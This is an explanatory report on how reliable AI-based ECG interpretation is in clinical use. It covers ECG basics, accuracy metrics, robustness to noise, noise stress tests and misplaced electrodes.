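# Reliability of AI-based ECG interpretation in clinical use: robustness to real-world recordings and the evidence needed before deployment

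## What does an AI system do with an ECG?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. The test is cheap and painless, and clinicians order it for chest pain, fainting and palpitations, before operations, and to monitor the effects of certain drugs. Computers have helped to read ECGs for more than sixty years. Pipberger and colleagues reported the first attempt in 1960, according to a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* reports that by 2006 programs were interpreting over 100 million ECGs a year. The older programs apply rules that people wrote, whereas an AI-ECG system uses a model trained on past recordings. An AI-ECG system may identify the same abnormalities as the older programs or detect diseases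 that doctors do not ordinarily diagnose from an ECG.

AI systems that interpret ECGs often perform well on archived recordings from the hospitals where they were developed. They may be less accurate on a busy ward or in an ambulance, where electrodes come loose, patients move and the ECG machines may differ from those used in development.

### The recording

A heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse in the upper part of the heart. The impulse spreads through the muscle and makes it contract, and the muscle then recharges for the next beat. This sequence has a standard shape on the trace. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the impulse spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows as the impulse crosses the ventricles, the large lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The trace then runs roughly level for a moment (the ST segment)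 until the T wave, a broader bump, appears as the ventricles recharge.

Much of ECG reading consists of comparing these parts with the normal pattern. If there are no P waves and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals, the rhythm is probably atrial fibrillation. An ST segment well above the baseline may mean that a blocked artery is cutting off blood to part of the heart muscle, but inflammation around the heart can also raise the segment, and some healthy people have a raised ST segment.

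For a resting ECG, a nurse or technician sticks ten electrodes on the patient, four on the limbs and six across the chest. The electrodes are the physical sensors, and a lead is a voltage trace that the machine computes from two or more of them. The ten electrodes give twelve leads, six from the limbs (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six from the chest (V1 to V6). Each lead shows the heart's activity from a different direction, so a problem in the lower wall of the heart appears mostly in II, III and aVF, and one in the front wall mostly in V3 and V4.

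The usual recording lasts ten seconds, and the machine stores the voltage in each lead about 500 times a second. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of American cardiology societies, explains this rate. Most of the diagnostic information in an adult's ECG lies below 100 Hz (cycles per second), but measuring the sharp QRS peak accurately requires frequencies up to 150 Hz. A machine needs about 500 samples a second to capture those frequencies and keep its amplitude errors to around 1%. Twelve leads of 5,000 samples each give an AI-ECG system 60,000 numbers to work from, sometimes along with the patient's age and sex and a few standard measurements.

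Other devices record for longer, with fewer leads. A Holter monitor is a portable recorder worn for a day or more, and it typically takes only around 200 samples a second, according to *Ventricular Depolarization Abnormalities and Their Role in Cardiac Risk Stratification*. Adhesive patches are similar but have no wires. A smartwatch usually records a single lead, equivalent to lead I, for as long as the wearer touches it. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, point out that wearable recordings have more movement artefact and less consistent electrode placement, and that the true diagnosis is often unclear.

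### Written rules and trained networks

Kligfield and colleagues divide the work of a conventional program into five steps. First, the program acquires and filters the signal. Second, it finds the beats, sets aside the atypical ones and averages the rest into one representative beat per lead. Third, it locates where each wave starts and ends. Fourth, it measures heights and durations. Fifth, it classifies the ECG by fixed criteria or a statistical formula.

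The criterion for ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), the classic ECG pattern of a heart attack, is one such rule. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström et al., 2026), a study of Swedish emergency departments, used a version that requires the ST segment to be at least 0.1 millivolts above the baseline in two neighbouring leads. In leads V2 and V3, the minimum is instead 0.15 millivolts for women, 0.2 for men aged 40 and over, and 0.25 for younger men.

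Anyone can check a rule-based conclusion against the trace. But the program finds only what someone wrote a rule for, and a mistake in locating a wave carries through to the diagnosis. Manufacturers also define the end of a wave differently. Kligfield and colleagues note that different programs can measure the same reference ECG differently enough to change its interpretation, and insist that a physician still confirm the computer's reading.

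A neural network learns from recordings instead of following criteria that people have written. It is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, developers feed it a recording for which they already have the answer, called the label. The network produces a score between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to move the score towards the label. Developers repeat this over hundreds of thousands of recordings, sometimes millions. Most ECG networks are convolutional, according to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026). They slide short numerical filters along the trace to pick out local shapes, then combine the results over longer stretches and across leads. Some newer models train first on unlabelled ECGs, for instance by filling in hidden stretches, and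 need fewer labelled examples afterwards.

Neural networks can also rely on the measurements that older programs make. EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released network from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, detects structural heart disease, meaning faults in the heart's valves, walls or pumping. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe how recordings are prepared for the network in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. Software reduces each recording from 500 to 250 samples a second, removes slow drift, clips extreme values and rescales each lead. The network then takes the waveform and seven other numbers: age, sex, two heart rates and three intervals between waves. Conventional programs measure the same rates and intervals, and these measurements can fail in the same way. At the Boston hospital where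 Otabor and colleagues tested the model, one of the intervals could not be measured in 15.3% of patients, most often because of atrial fibrillation, and the software entered a zero. The network returns twelve scores, eleven for particular conditions and one for structural heart disease of any kind.

A neural network also has no explicit criterion that a clinician can check. Shaulian and colleagues warn that a model may rely on artefacts or quirks of its training data instead of signals from the heart. Maps that highlight the influential parts of a trace help only a little, since different methods can highlight different parts of the same ECG.

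### Three tasks, and what counts as the right answer

Researchers need a reference standard to train or evaluate any of these systems. This is the test or expert judgement they take as the truth, and it varies considerably by task.

The oldest task is naming rhythms and visible abnormalities, such as atrial fibrillation or delayed conduction between the chambers. The reference standard is normally a cardiologist's final reading of the same ECG, which *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* describes as the commonly accepted choice. Accuracy on this task therefore means agreement with an expert, so a network that reads a trace correctly is marked wrong if the cardiologist misread it.

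Flagging an acute heart attack requires evidence from outside the ECG. For decades doctors have used STEMI, an ECG pattern, to decide who needs an emergency procedure to reopen an artery. The underlying event is occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a heart attack from a blocked coronary artery, which can occur with or without that pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* explains that patients with a blocked artery but no STEMI pattern may wait a long time for treatment. In the study by Lindow and colleagues, only 43% of the 467 patients with OMI received a STEMI diagnosis.

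The usual reference standard for OMI is angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries with injected dye. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* describes a network developed with 540,372 emergency ECGs paired with angiography results. Such labels let a network learn signs of a blockage that no written criterion covers. Where patients had no angiogram, Lindow and colleagues relied on a very high blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Even troponin was unreliable for 22 patients who died within three days, so the reviewers consulted the ECG itself and counted 15 of them as OMI. Those 15 cases out of 467 will not distort the result much, but their reference diagnosis depended partly on the ECG, the test under study.

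The newest task is detecting disease that most ECG readers cannot see in the trace. Shaulian and colleagues describe how Attia and colleagues trained a network in 2019 to detect when the heart pumps weakly, using ECGs from more than 44,000 patients who had also had an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). Others have since trained networks to detect thickened heart muscle, valve disease and pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs).

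Most of this work uses an echocardiogram as the reference standard, with cut-offs chosen by researchers. Attia and colleagues counted pumping as weak when the left ventricle ejected 35% or less of its blood with each beat, while EchoNext-Mini uses a limit of 45%. EchoNext-Mini also uses limits of 1.3 centimetres for muscle thickness and 45 mmHg for pressure in the lung arteries. The pressure label is the least reliable of these, because ultrasound only estimates pressure. The definitive test is a catheter in the right side of the heart, and Shaulian and colleagues criticise many pulmonary hypertension studies for not using it. EchoNext's labelling convention also counts a missing field as "no disease". When Otabor and colleagues used other measurements to fill in missing grades for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, 278 of 40,606 assumed negatives (under 1%) turned out to be positive,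 so the convention did little harm in this case.

The signs of disease that an AI system detects in an ECG are not always invisible to cardiologists. On a set of 3,200 ECGs, the full EchoNext model scored 77% at identifying structural heart disease and cardiologists scored 64%, according to TechTarget. Other signals seem to be beyond human readers altogether. Shaulian and colleagues report that when cardiologists reviewed normal-looking ECGs from which a network had predicted death within a year, they could not reliably find the pattern.

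### Measuring accuracy

A network outputs a score for each ECG, and the system reports a finding if the score is at or above a set threshold. Lindow and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to test Queen of Hearts, a commercial network for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) from the Slovak company Powerful Medical.

| | OMI | No OMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 243 | 237 | 480 |
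| Not flagged | 224 | 23,807 | 24,031 |
| Total | 467 | 24,044 | 24,511 |

Sensitivity is the percentage of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 243 of 467, or 52%. Specificity is the percentage of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 23,807 of 24,044, or 99%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the system flags more people both with and without the condition. Sensitivity also depends on which patients a study includes. Swedish ambulances take patients with an obvious STEMI straight to the heart unit, so the emergency departments in this study did not see those easier cases.

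Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every positive case scores above every negative one.

A model can have a respectable AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Otabor and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.765 for EchoNext-Mini in detecting pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. Only 0.6% of their patients had the condition, and averaged over the possible thresholds, about 2% of the people flagged would have had it. The model's scores also can't be read as probabilities, since its mean score for effusion was 0.39, more than sixty times the true rate.

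What a doctor facing an alert wants to know is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people tested:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose a hypothetical system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. Among 10,000 people in a heart clinic where 20% have the disease, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 sick people and 800 of the 8,000 healthy ones, so its PPV is 1,800/2,600, or 69%. Among 10,000 people at routine check-ups, where 1% have the disease, the same system flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Its PPV drops to 90/1,080, or about 8%, which means that eleven in twelve of its alerts are false.

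When a condition is rare, a small difference in specificity can have a large effect on PPV. In the Swedish data, the STEMI criteria had a specificity of 98% and a PPV of 17%, while Queen of Hearts had a specificity of 99% and a PPV of 51%. Some of the gap in PPV comes from the lower sensitivity of the criteria (23%). The rest comes from the one-point difference in specificity, which roughly doubles the false alarms among the 98 in 100 patients who have no blocked artery.

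### Robustness and generalisation

A system can lose accuracy through poor robustness or poor generalisation. A robust system gives the same output when the patient shivers or an electrode works loose, because the correct answer has not changed. Researchers can test this by degrading a good recording and comparing the two outputs. A system that generalises stays accurate with different patients, at a different hospital or on a different make of machine, where the recordings may be clean. Testing this requires new data.

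Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the institutions that supplied its training data. Patients often have several ECGs on file, and Shaulian and colleagues caution against putting one person's recordings in both the training and test sets, because the model is then tested partly on patients it was trained on. External validation tests the finished model on data from institutions that played no part in its development. Scores usually fall. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reviews work by Al-Zaiti and colleagues, who built a model for detecting blocked arteries. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 internally and 0.87 at two outside sites, where it still outperformed clinicians (0.80) and commercial software (0.75). EchoNext-Mini's score fell from 0.820 on its own test set to 0.790 in Boston. Its score for aortic stenosis fell from 0.859 to 0.783, while its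 score for a leaking mitral valve did not change.

An external validation that excludes flawed recordings can provide very little evidence about robustness. Otabor and colleagues excluded ECGs with poor quality or reversed leads before they ran the model. Lindow and colleagues excluded 2,032 of 26,545 patients because they had no ECG or an unacceptable one. Both studies offer good evidence about new patients with readable recordings, but neither measured how the model performed on the excluded ECGs.

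## How much does noise reduce accuracy?

Researchers often exclude an ECG because of noise, meaning voltage in the trace that does not come from the heart. A heartbeat produces only about a millivolt at the skin, and a tensed muscle or a tugged cable can produce as much. How much noise reduces accuracy depends partly on its strength and partly on its shape, since some noise looks like signs of disease.

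### Four kinds of noise

Baseline wander is a slow rise and fall of the whole trace as the patient breathes or shifts position. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* (2025) gives its frequency range as about 0.05 to 1 Hz and leaves it out of testing on the grounds that such slow movement does not change the shape of the waves. That is reasonable for the QRS complex, which lasts about a tenth of a second, but not for the ST segment, which doctors judge by its height above the baseline. An upward drift of 0.1 millivolts between the start of a beat and its ST segment is as large as the elevation that defines a STEMI in most leads.

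Muscle noise is a fast, ragged line caused by electrical activity in muscles other than the heart. Its frequencies overlap those of the ECG and extend above them. In *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*, Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023) simulated muscle noise at 12–50 Hz and 100–150 Hz, and tremor at 3–12 Hz. Muscle noise can hide the small P waves, which makes the trace look more like atrial fibrillation. A regular tremor can look like atrial flutter, a fast rhythm that draws a sawtooth line between the QRS complexes.

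Mains interference comes from the power supply and occurs at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country, and at multiples of that frequency. It thickens the ECG trace and hides small notches in the QRS complex, but it is the easiest noise to remove because its frequency is known in advance.

Electrode motion is the worst of the four kinds of noise. When an electrode shifts or the skin under it stretches, the voltage at the contact changes, and the trace shows large, abrupt swings. PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological recordings, distributes the standard samples of ECG noise in its *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, which describes electrode motion as the most troublesome kind because it can look like ectopic beats (extra beats that start in the wrong part of the heart) and simple filters cannot easily remove it. Researchers disagree about its frequencies. Khunte and colleagues represented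 it with noise at 50–100 Hz, whereas *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* (2026) simulated motion with drifts of 0.5–2 Hz and random walks. Real electrode motion covers a wide range of frequencies, so filtering out a single band does not remove it.

### What filters take away

ECG machines and AI-ECG systems filter the signal before they interpret it. A high-pass filter removes slow changes such as baseline wander, a low-pass filter removes fast ones such as muscle noise, and a notch filter removes a narrow band around the mains frequency. Each filter also removes part of the heart's signal.

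The ST segment is the most vulnerable part because it is nearly level, and a high-pass filter cannot separate a level stretch of the heartbeat from slow drift. As a rough calculation, suppose the QRS complex is a triangle 1 millivolt high and 0.08 seconds wide, and the recording passes through the simplest kind of high-pass filter with a cut-off of 0.5 Hz. This filter subtracts a running average of the recent signal, with a time constant of 1/(2π × 0.5), or 0.32 seconds. The area under the triangle is 0.04 millivolt-seconds. Just after the QRS complex, the running average is therefore a little under 0.04/0.32 = 0.125 millivolts, and the filter lowers a level ST segment by about 0.11 millivolts. If the QRS complex points downwards, as it normally does in V1 and V2, the filter raises the ST segment instead. With a cut-off of 0.05 Hz, the time constant is ten times longer and the error falls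 to about 0.01 millivolts.

Kligfield and colleagues therefore recommend a cut-off of 0.05 Hz, but allow up to 0.67 Hz for digital filters that do not shift parts of the signal in time. A computer can avoid this shift by running the filter forwards and then backwards over a stored recording. This spreads the error evenly on both sides of the QRS complex, so the ST segment keeps its height relative to the baseline before it.

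A low-pass filter set at 40 Hz gives a much smoother trace, but it reduces the height of the QRS complex and can erase the notches and small initial dips that are signs of scarred heart muscle. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (Boulanger, 2026) filters wearable recordings to roughly 0.5–40 Hz to separate normal from abnormal beats. That range is reasonable for analysing rhythm but would be a poor choice for detecting a blocked artery.

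### Signal-to-noise ratio

Researchers describe the strength of noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), usually in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{noise power}}\right)$$

Power here is the average of the squared voltage. At 6 dB, the heart signal has $10^{0.6}$, or about 4, times the power of the noise, so its amplitude is about twice as large. At 0 dB the two amplitudes are equal, and at −6 dB the noise amplitude is about twice that of the heart signal. At 20 dB the noise amplitude is a tenth that of the heart signal.

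*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these levels with Gaussian noise, which is random and independent from one sample to the next. A reader can barely see the noise at 24 dB, but at 6 dB it hides the P and T waves while leaving the QRS complexes recognisable.

Decibel figures from different studies are often not comparable, because an ECG is flat for much of the time and there are several ways to measure its power. Li and colleagues average the power over the whole segment. The original mixing program, PhysioNet's *nst*, instead squares the height of the QRS complex and divides by eight. According to its manual, the whole-segment average rises with the heart rate, although a faster heart does not make any one QRS complex easier to find. For an artificial trace with one triangular spike a second, 1 millivolt high and 0.08 seconds wide, the whole-segment method gives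 a power of 0.027 and PhysioNet's method gives 0.125. With the same noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore almost 7 dB higher by PhysioNet's method. A system that performs well at 6 dB in one study may have been tested with about as much noise as a system that performs poorly at 0 dB in another.

Khunte and colleagues report SNR as a plain ratio rather than in decibels. Their most severe level is an SNR of 0.5, which they describe as "twice as much noise as signal". This is about −3 dB if the ratio compares powers. A reader who took it for 0.5 dB would think the signal was slightly stronger than the noise.

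### The noise stress test

It is hard to measure the effect of noise on ordinary recordings. If a program misreads a noisy ECG, the noise may be to blame, or the program might have misread that patient anyway. Experts may also be unable to agree on the correct reading. George Moody and colleagues at MIT published a way round this in 1984, and researchers still use it. It works like this:

1. Choose a clean recording with known beat labels, ideally one that the program already reads without error. Moody's group used two half-hour recordings from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a collection in which experts have labelled every beat.
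2. Take a recording of noise alone. Moody's group put standard electrodes on the limbs of physically active volunteers, in positions where the heartbeat did not show, and picked out half an hour each of baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion.
3. Multiply the noise by a factor that gives the desired SNR. If noise and signal start with equal power, a 6 dB test multiplies the noise by 0.5.
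4. Add the noise to the ECG. The standard schedule leaves the first five minutes clean, then alternates two noisy minutes with two clean ones. The clean stretches show how quickly the program recovers.
5. Run the program again and compare its output with the original labels, which are still correct even if no human could now read the trace.

PhysioNet's ready-made set applies electrode motion at six levels from 24 down to −6 dB. The number of most interest is usually the lowest SNR at which the program still performs acceptably. (A US standard for portable recorders, EC38, requires makers to report results on this set but names no pass mark.)

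The current version of the test uses shorter clips and many more combinations of recording, noise type and noise level. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026), which evaluates a system for cleaning up noisy ECGs, uses ten-second clips from eight MIT-BIH recordings that its model never trained on. It adds five kinds of noise (the usual four and a mixture) at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB, with 20 clips for each combination, or 4,000 clips in total. It then repeats the test on 387 recordings from PTB-XL, a public archive of twelve-lead hospital ECGs. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025) also adds recorded electrode-motion noise to PTB-XL, to imitate wearable recordings while keeping the hospital diagnoses.

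Real noise tends to come in mixtures, and *DR-net-Mamba* (2026) trains its noise-removal network on four kinds at once. Baseline wander is the strongest, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 2.5 dB, followed by muscle noise at 7.5 dB, electrode motion at 12.5 dB and Gaussian noise at 22.5 dB. If the four are independent, their combined power gives an overall SNR of about 1 dB. The study uses the first 15 minutes of the noise recordings for training and the rest for testing and evaluation. Otherwise, a network could do well by learning those particular stretches of noise.

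Nearly everyone uses the same 90 minutes of recorded noise, however, which came from a few volunteers wearing one type of recorder decades ago. Good results on it don't show that a system can handle noise from other people or recorders. *A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings* describes a way to collect more noise. The method aligns all the beats in a healthy person's recording, computes the median beat and subtracts it from each one, leaving an estimate of that device's noise.

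### Networks trained on clean and on noisy ECGs

Khunte and colleagues ran one of the most informative tests, though it is now a few years old. They developed two networks to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle from a single lead, using 385,601 hospital ECGs from Yale, each with an echocardiogram taken within 15 days. They trained one network on the ordinary lead I signals. For the other, they included every ECG twice during training and added artificial noise in one of four frequency bands at a random strength. They then tested both networks on ECGs from patients held out from training, with recorded noise that had not been used in training either. This noise came from the three MIT-BIH recordings and from a KardiaMobile 6L, a pocket-sized ECG device.

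On clean ECGs, both networks had an AUROC of 0.90. The table gives the results with twice as much noise as signal. To measure specificity, the researchers set each network's threshold in advance to catch 90% of cases in clean recordings.

| Noise added | AUROC, standard | AUROC, noise-trained | Specificity, standard | Specificity, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 69% | 68% |
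| Portable device | 0.72 | 0.87 | 13% | 52% |
| Electrode motion | 0.79 | 0.86 | 8% | 40% |
| Muscle | 0.81 | 0.87 | 21% | 61% |
| Baseline wander | 0.80 | 0.88 | 16% | 63% |

The specificity columns are more worrying than the AUROCs. At the preset threshold, the standard network flagged 87% of people with no weakness, even though its AUROC of 0.72 suggests a mediocre but usable test. Noise had raised almost everyone's score, so the network still caught 97% of true cases, mainly because it flagged nearly everybody. Its PPV fell from 21% to 9%. Noise training prevented more than half of the loss in both AUROC and specificity for every kind of noise, but false alarms still rose. The noise-trained network flagged 32% of people without the condition on clean traces, 48% with portable-device noise and 60% with electrode motion. Milder noise also lowered specificity. With twice as much signal as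 portable-device noise, specificity was 40% for the standard network and 64% for the noise-trained one.

The portable-device result is based on a single 30-second recording. Khunte and colleagues manually separated its frequencies into strong ones, which they took to be heartbeat, and weak ones, which they took to be noise. They then amplified the weak part until it was stronger than the ECG. This is a severe test, but it does not show how the networks would perform on typical KardiaMobile recordings.

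In another older study, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of noise in training from its effect in use. They took 2,678 ECGs that showed atrial fibrillation, ST depression or neither, filtered them heavily, and added MIT-BIH noise at 5–10 dB. They then turned lead II into two kinds of image for a network originally trained on photographs. They measured the network's performance by F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number between 0 and 1.

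Venton and colleagues trained and tested a network on clean ECGs, and it scored 0.70 with one kind of image and 0.79 with the other. When they trained and tested on the full mixture of noise, the scores were 0.65 and 0.77. The large losses, up to 0.18, occurred when a network trained on clean ECGs was tested on noisy ones. Networks trained on noisy ECGs and tested on clean ones lost less than 0.05. Much of the loss at 5–10 dB therefore occurred because the network had not been trained on noisy ECGs; most of the diagnostic information was still in the trace.

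Both studies suggest that adding noise in training only slightly reduces accuracy on clean recordings. Many developers have adopted the practice. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) train a model on corrupted ECGs and on ECGs with missing leads, and report that it consistently ranked first or second across the conditions they tested on PTB-XL. Boulanger trained a network on a mixture of signal-to-noise ratios (24, 12 and 6 dB) and found that it still worked with stronger noise than any in its training data. Its accuracy at separating normal from abnormal beats was 99.5% on clean signals and 88.2% at −6 dB, far better than after training at a single ratio. However, accuracy can make a poor classifier look good on this task, because most beats are normal. By Li and colleagues' count, 83% of the beats in the MIT-BIH database are normal, so a program that called every beat normal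 would be right about 83% of the time across the whole database.

### Which diagnoses fail first

The same imbalance can hide serious losses of accuracy in the rarer diagnoses. Li and colleagues built DeepArrhythmia around a language model that labels each heartbeat as normal, an early beat from above the ventricles, an early beat from the ventricles, or a fusion of a normal and a ventricular beat. They added Gaussian noise or baseline wander at 24, 18, 12 and 6 dB to 400 ten-second segments chosen to contain many abnormal beats.

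Gaussian noise at 6 dB reduced accuracy more for ventricular beats than for normal beats. F1 fell from 0.848 to 0.755 for ventricular beats and from 0.916 to 0.899 for normal beats. This makes sense because a ventricular beat stands out mainly by its wide, misshapen QRS complex, and noise damages shape more than timing. F1 over all 5,374 beats fell only from 0.848 to 0.820, which understates the drop for ventricular beats. When every beat type counts equally, F1 fell from 0.561 to 0.487.

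Li and colleagues also kept the noise from affecting beat timing. DeepArrhythmia first locates each heartbeat and then classifies it, and in the noise tests they kept the beat locations and the intervals between beats from the clean recording. This separated the effect of signal noise from that of timing errors, which they measured in a different experiment. Shifting a detected beat by 6 to 30 samples (17 to 83 milliseconds) lowered F1 by 0.256 for shifted early beats from above the ventricles and by 0.137 for shifted ventricular ones. Inserting a false beat lowered F1 by 0.302 for the real early beats from above the ventricles, and the system labeled 63% of the false beats abnormal.

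Electrode motion can produce such false beats, but Li and colleagues did not test it, so their figures from 24 to 6 dB probably understate how much noise would reduce the complete system's accuracy on a moving patient. It is hard to say by how much, since adding the two losses would assume that they are independent. Good noise removal may keep beat positions fairly accurate even at quite low signal-to-noise ratios, although detecting a beat is much easier than classifying it. *DCPA-SNN, Direct-Coding-Physics-Aware Spiking Neural Network* (2026) reports that after its network cleaned ECGs with added electrode motion, a detector found every QRS peak from 0 to 4 dB and missed some only below 0 dB.

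DeepArrhythmia's safeguard may offer less protection than its developers suggest. When the system's confidence is low, it obtains extra measurements of the waves before answering. Noise lowers confidence and so triggers this step, and Li and colleagues conclude that the mechanism "fails safe". But the extra measurements come from the same noisy trace. On one of their four datasets, where they suspect poor signals or unreliable labels, these measurements made the results worse.

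In the Peak-Enhanced Attention Network study, which simulated wearable noise, a mixture of artificial muscle and motion noise at 0 dB lowered the F1 for atrial fibrillation from 0.857 to 0.795. F1 again fell more for classes with fewer training examples than for common ones. Some standard measurements on an ECG printout are also more sensitive to noise than others. In 2016, Firoozabadi, Gregg and Babaeizadeh of Philips Healthcare made 3,193 noisy twelve-lead ECGs and set a separate noise limit for each measurement, because any single limit would either accept bad values or discard good ones.

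### How far to trust added noise

Many tests use Gaussian noise because it is easy to generate and control, but it is also easy to filter out. In a recording with 500 samples a second, its power is spread evenly up to 250 Hz. A 40 Hz low-pass filter removes 84% of that power, which improves the SNR by about 8 dB before the network processes the signal. A convolutional network can learn to do much the same. Electrode-motion noise is harder to filter out because far more of its power is at the same frequencies as the heartbeat. In *From one to twelve* (2026), which reconstructs a twelve-lead ECG from lead I, adding Gaussian noise at 10 dB raised the correlation with the true leads from 0.673 to 0.686. Noise cannot add information about the heart, so this result is better evidence that the test is weak than that the model is strong. According to the paper, simulated noise is no substitute for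 real wearable recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) has a better design, with Gaussian noise and recorded MIT-BIH noise each applied from 15 down to 0 dB.

Results also depend on whether the noise is added before or after filtering. Li and colleagues added baseline wander before their system's own drift removal, and even at 6 dB the overall F1 fell by only half a point out of 100. *TRACE* (2026) compares several twelve-lead networks and adds a slow 0.2 Hz wave after the filtering stage, so that the filter cannot remove it. Drift was the only disturbance in that study that changed the ranking of the networks trained in the same way. On PTB-XL, the TRACE network led that group on clean recordings, with Gaussian noise and with missing leads. Under drift it fell behind two networks that had first trained on unlabelled ECGs (an F1 of 52 out of 100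 against more than 56). This shows that a network can depend heavily on a filter that another hospital may have set differently or left out. It does not prove that drift is worse in general, because the drift was much stronger than the Gaussian noise, at about 3 dB against 14 dB.

Twelve-lead noise tests also don't reproduce the effect of a slipped electrode, which disturbs only the leads that use it. A loose left-arm electrode disturbs leads I and III but not lead II, so a network could in principle use lead II to check the others. *TRACE* instead adds independent noise to every lead and identical drift to all twelve. PhysioNet's program has only two channels of noise and reuses them in turn when a recording has more than two leads.

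Deliberate interference can mislead a network far more than accidental noise of the same size. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han et al., 2020) showed that small, smooth changes to single-lead ECGs, invisible to human experts, could cause a network to misclassify the rhythm. An attacker finds such a change by calculating which direction moves the network's score the most. If the score were a simple weighted sum of 5,000 samples, a random disturbance would typically move it only about one seventieth (1/√5,000) as far as the worst disturbance of the same size. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often a shivering patient will get a wrong reading, but it does show that a change too small to see can cause one. Electrode motion falls between the two cases because it is accidental but can produce swings that resemble real beats.

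PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* answers the main objections to the method. Critics point out that not all noise simply adds to the signal, since an electrode that comes off, for instance, removes the heart signal altogether. They also point out that the recorded samples may differ from noise in the clinic. PhysioNet concedes both points but argues that most of the troublesome noise does add to the signal, and that the samples closely match the noise in ordinary portable recordings. That seems a fair defence of the test as a way to measure the effect of noise in isolation.

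A noise stress test may not predict accuracy on real patients well, because noise and illness do not occur independently. Someone climbing stairs produces muscle noise and electrode motion, but also has a faster heartbeat and perhaps a temporary shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The test adds noise from a moving person to the heartbeat of someone who may have been lying still. PhysioNet notes the link between activity, noise and temporary shortages of blood supply, and warns that discarding noisy stretches can bias the evaluation of a program meant to detect the shortages. Boulanger adds that few studies count false alarms in healthy people during everyday activities, although false alarms are the main obstacle to using wearable monitors. Measuring false alarms in everyday life requires recordings of people who are moving.

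## What happens when electrodes are misplaced or missing?

If a nurse swaps two cables or places an electrode a few centimetres too high, the ECG machine records a noise-free signal from the wrong place. An AI-ECG system may then report a disease the patient doesn't have or miss one they do have.

### Swapped limb electrodes

Let RA, LA and LL stand for the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg. The right-leg electrode is an electrical ground and does not appear in the equations. Leads I, II and III are simple differences:

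$$\text{I} = \text{LA} - \text{RA} \qquad \text{II} = \text{LL} - \text{RA} \qquad \text{III} = \text{LL} - \text{LA}$$

The other limb leads compare one electrode with the average of the other two:

$$\text{aVR} = \text{RA} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LA} + \text{LL}) \qquad \text{aVL} = \text{LA} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{RA} + \text{LL}) \qquad \text{aVF} = \text{LL} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{RA} + \text{LA})$$

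Each chest lead is the voltage at its own electrode minus the average of RA, LA and LL.

If someone swaps the two arm cables, the machine computes lead I as RA − LA, so lead I comes out upside down. It computes lead II as LL − LA, which is the true lead III, and lead III as LL − RA, which is the true lead II. Leads aVR and aVL also trade places. Lead aVF and the six chest leads don't change, because the arm voltages enter them only as a sum.

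Checking that III = II − I, as the equations require, cannot detect swapped electrodes. In the swapped recording, lead II minus lead I is the true III plus the true I, which equals the true II, and the machine has printed the true II as lead III. The check passes for every possible swap because RA cancels out of II − I, whatever voltage the machine records as RA.

The table shows what the machine prints under each label after two common swaps. A minus sign means that the lead is upside down.

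| Label on the ECG | Arms swapped | Left arm and left leg swapped |
|---|---|---|
| I | −I | II |
| II | III | I |
| III | II | −III |
| aVR | aVL | aVR |
| aVL | aVR | aVF |
| aVF | aVF | aVL |
| V1–V6 | V1–V6 | V1–V6 |

A swap of the left arm and left leg electrodes is harder to spot, because leads I and II are both normally upright and lead III varies considerably between healthy people.

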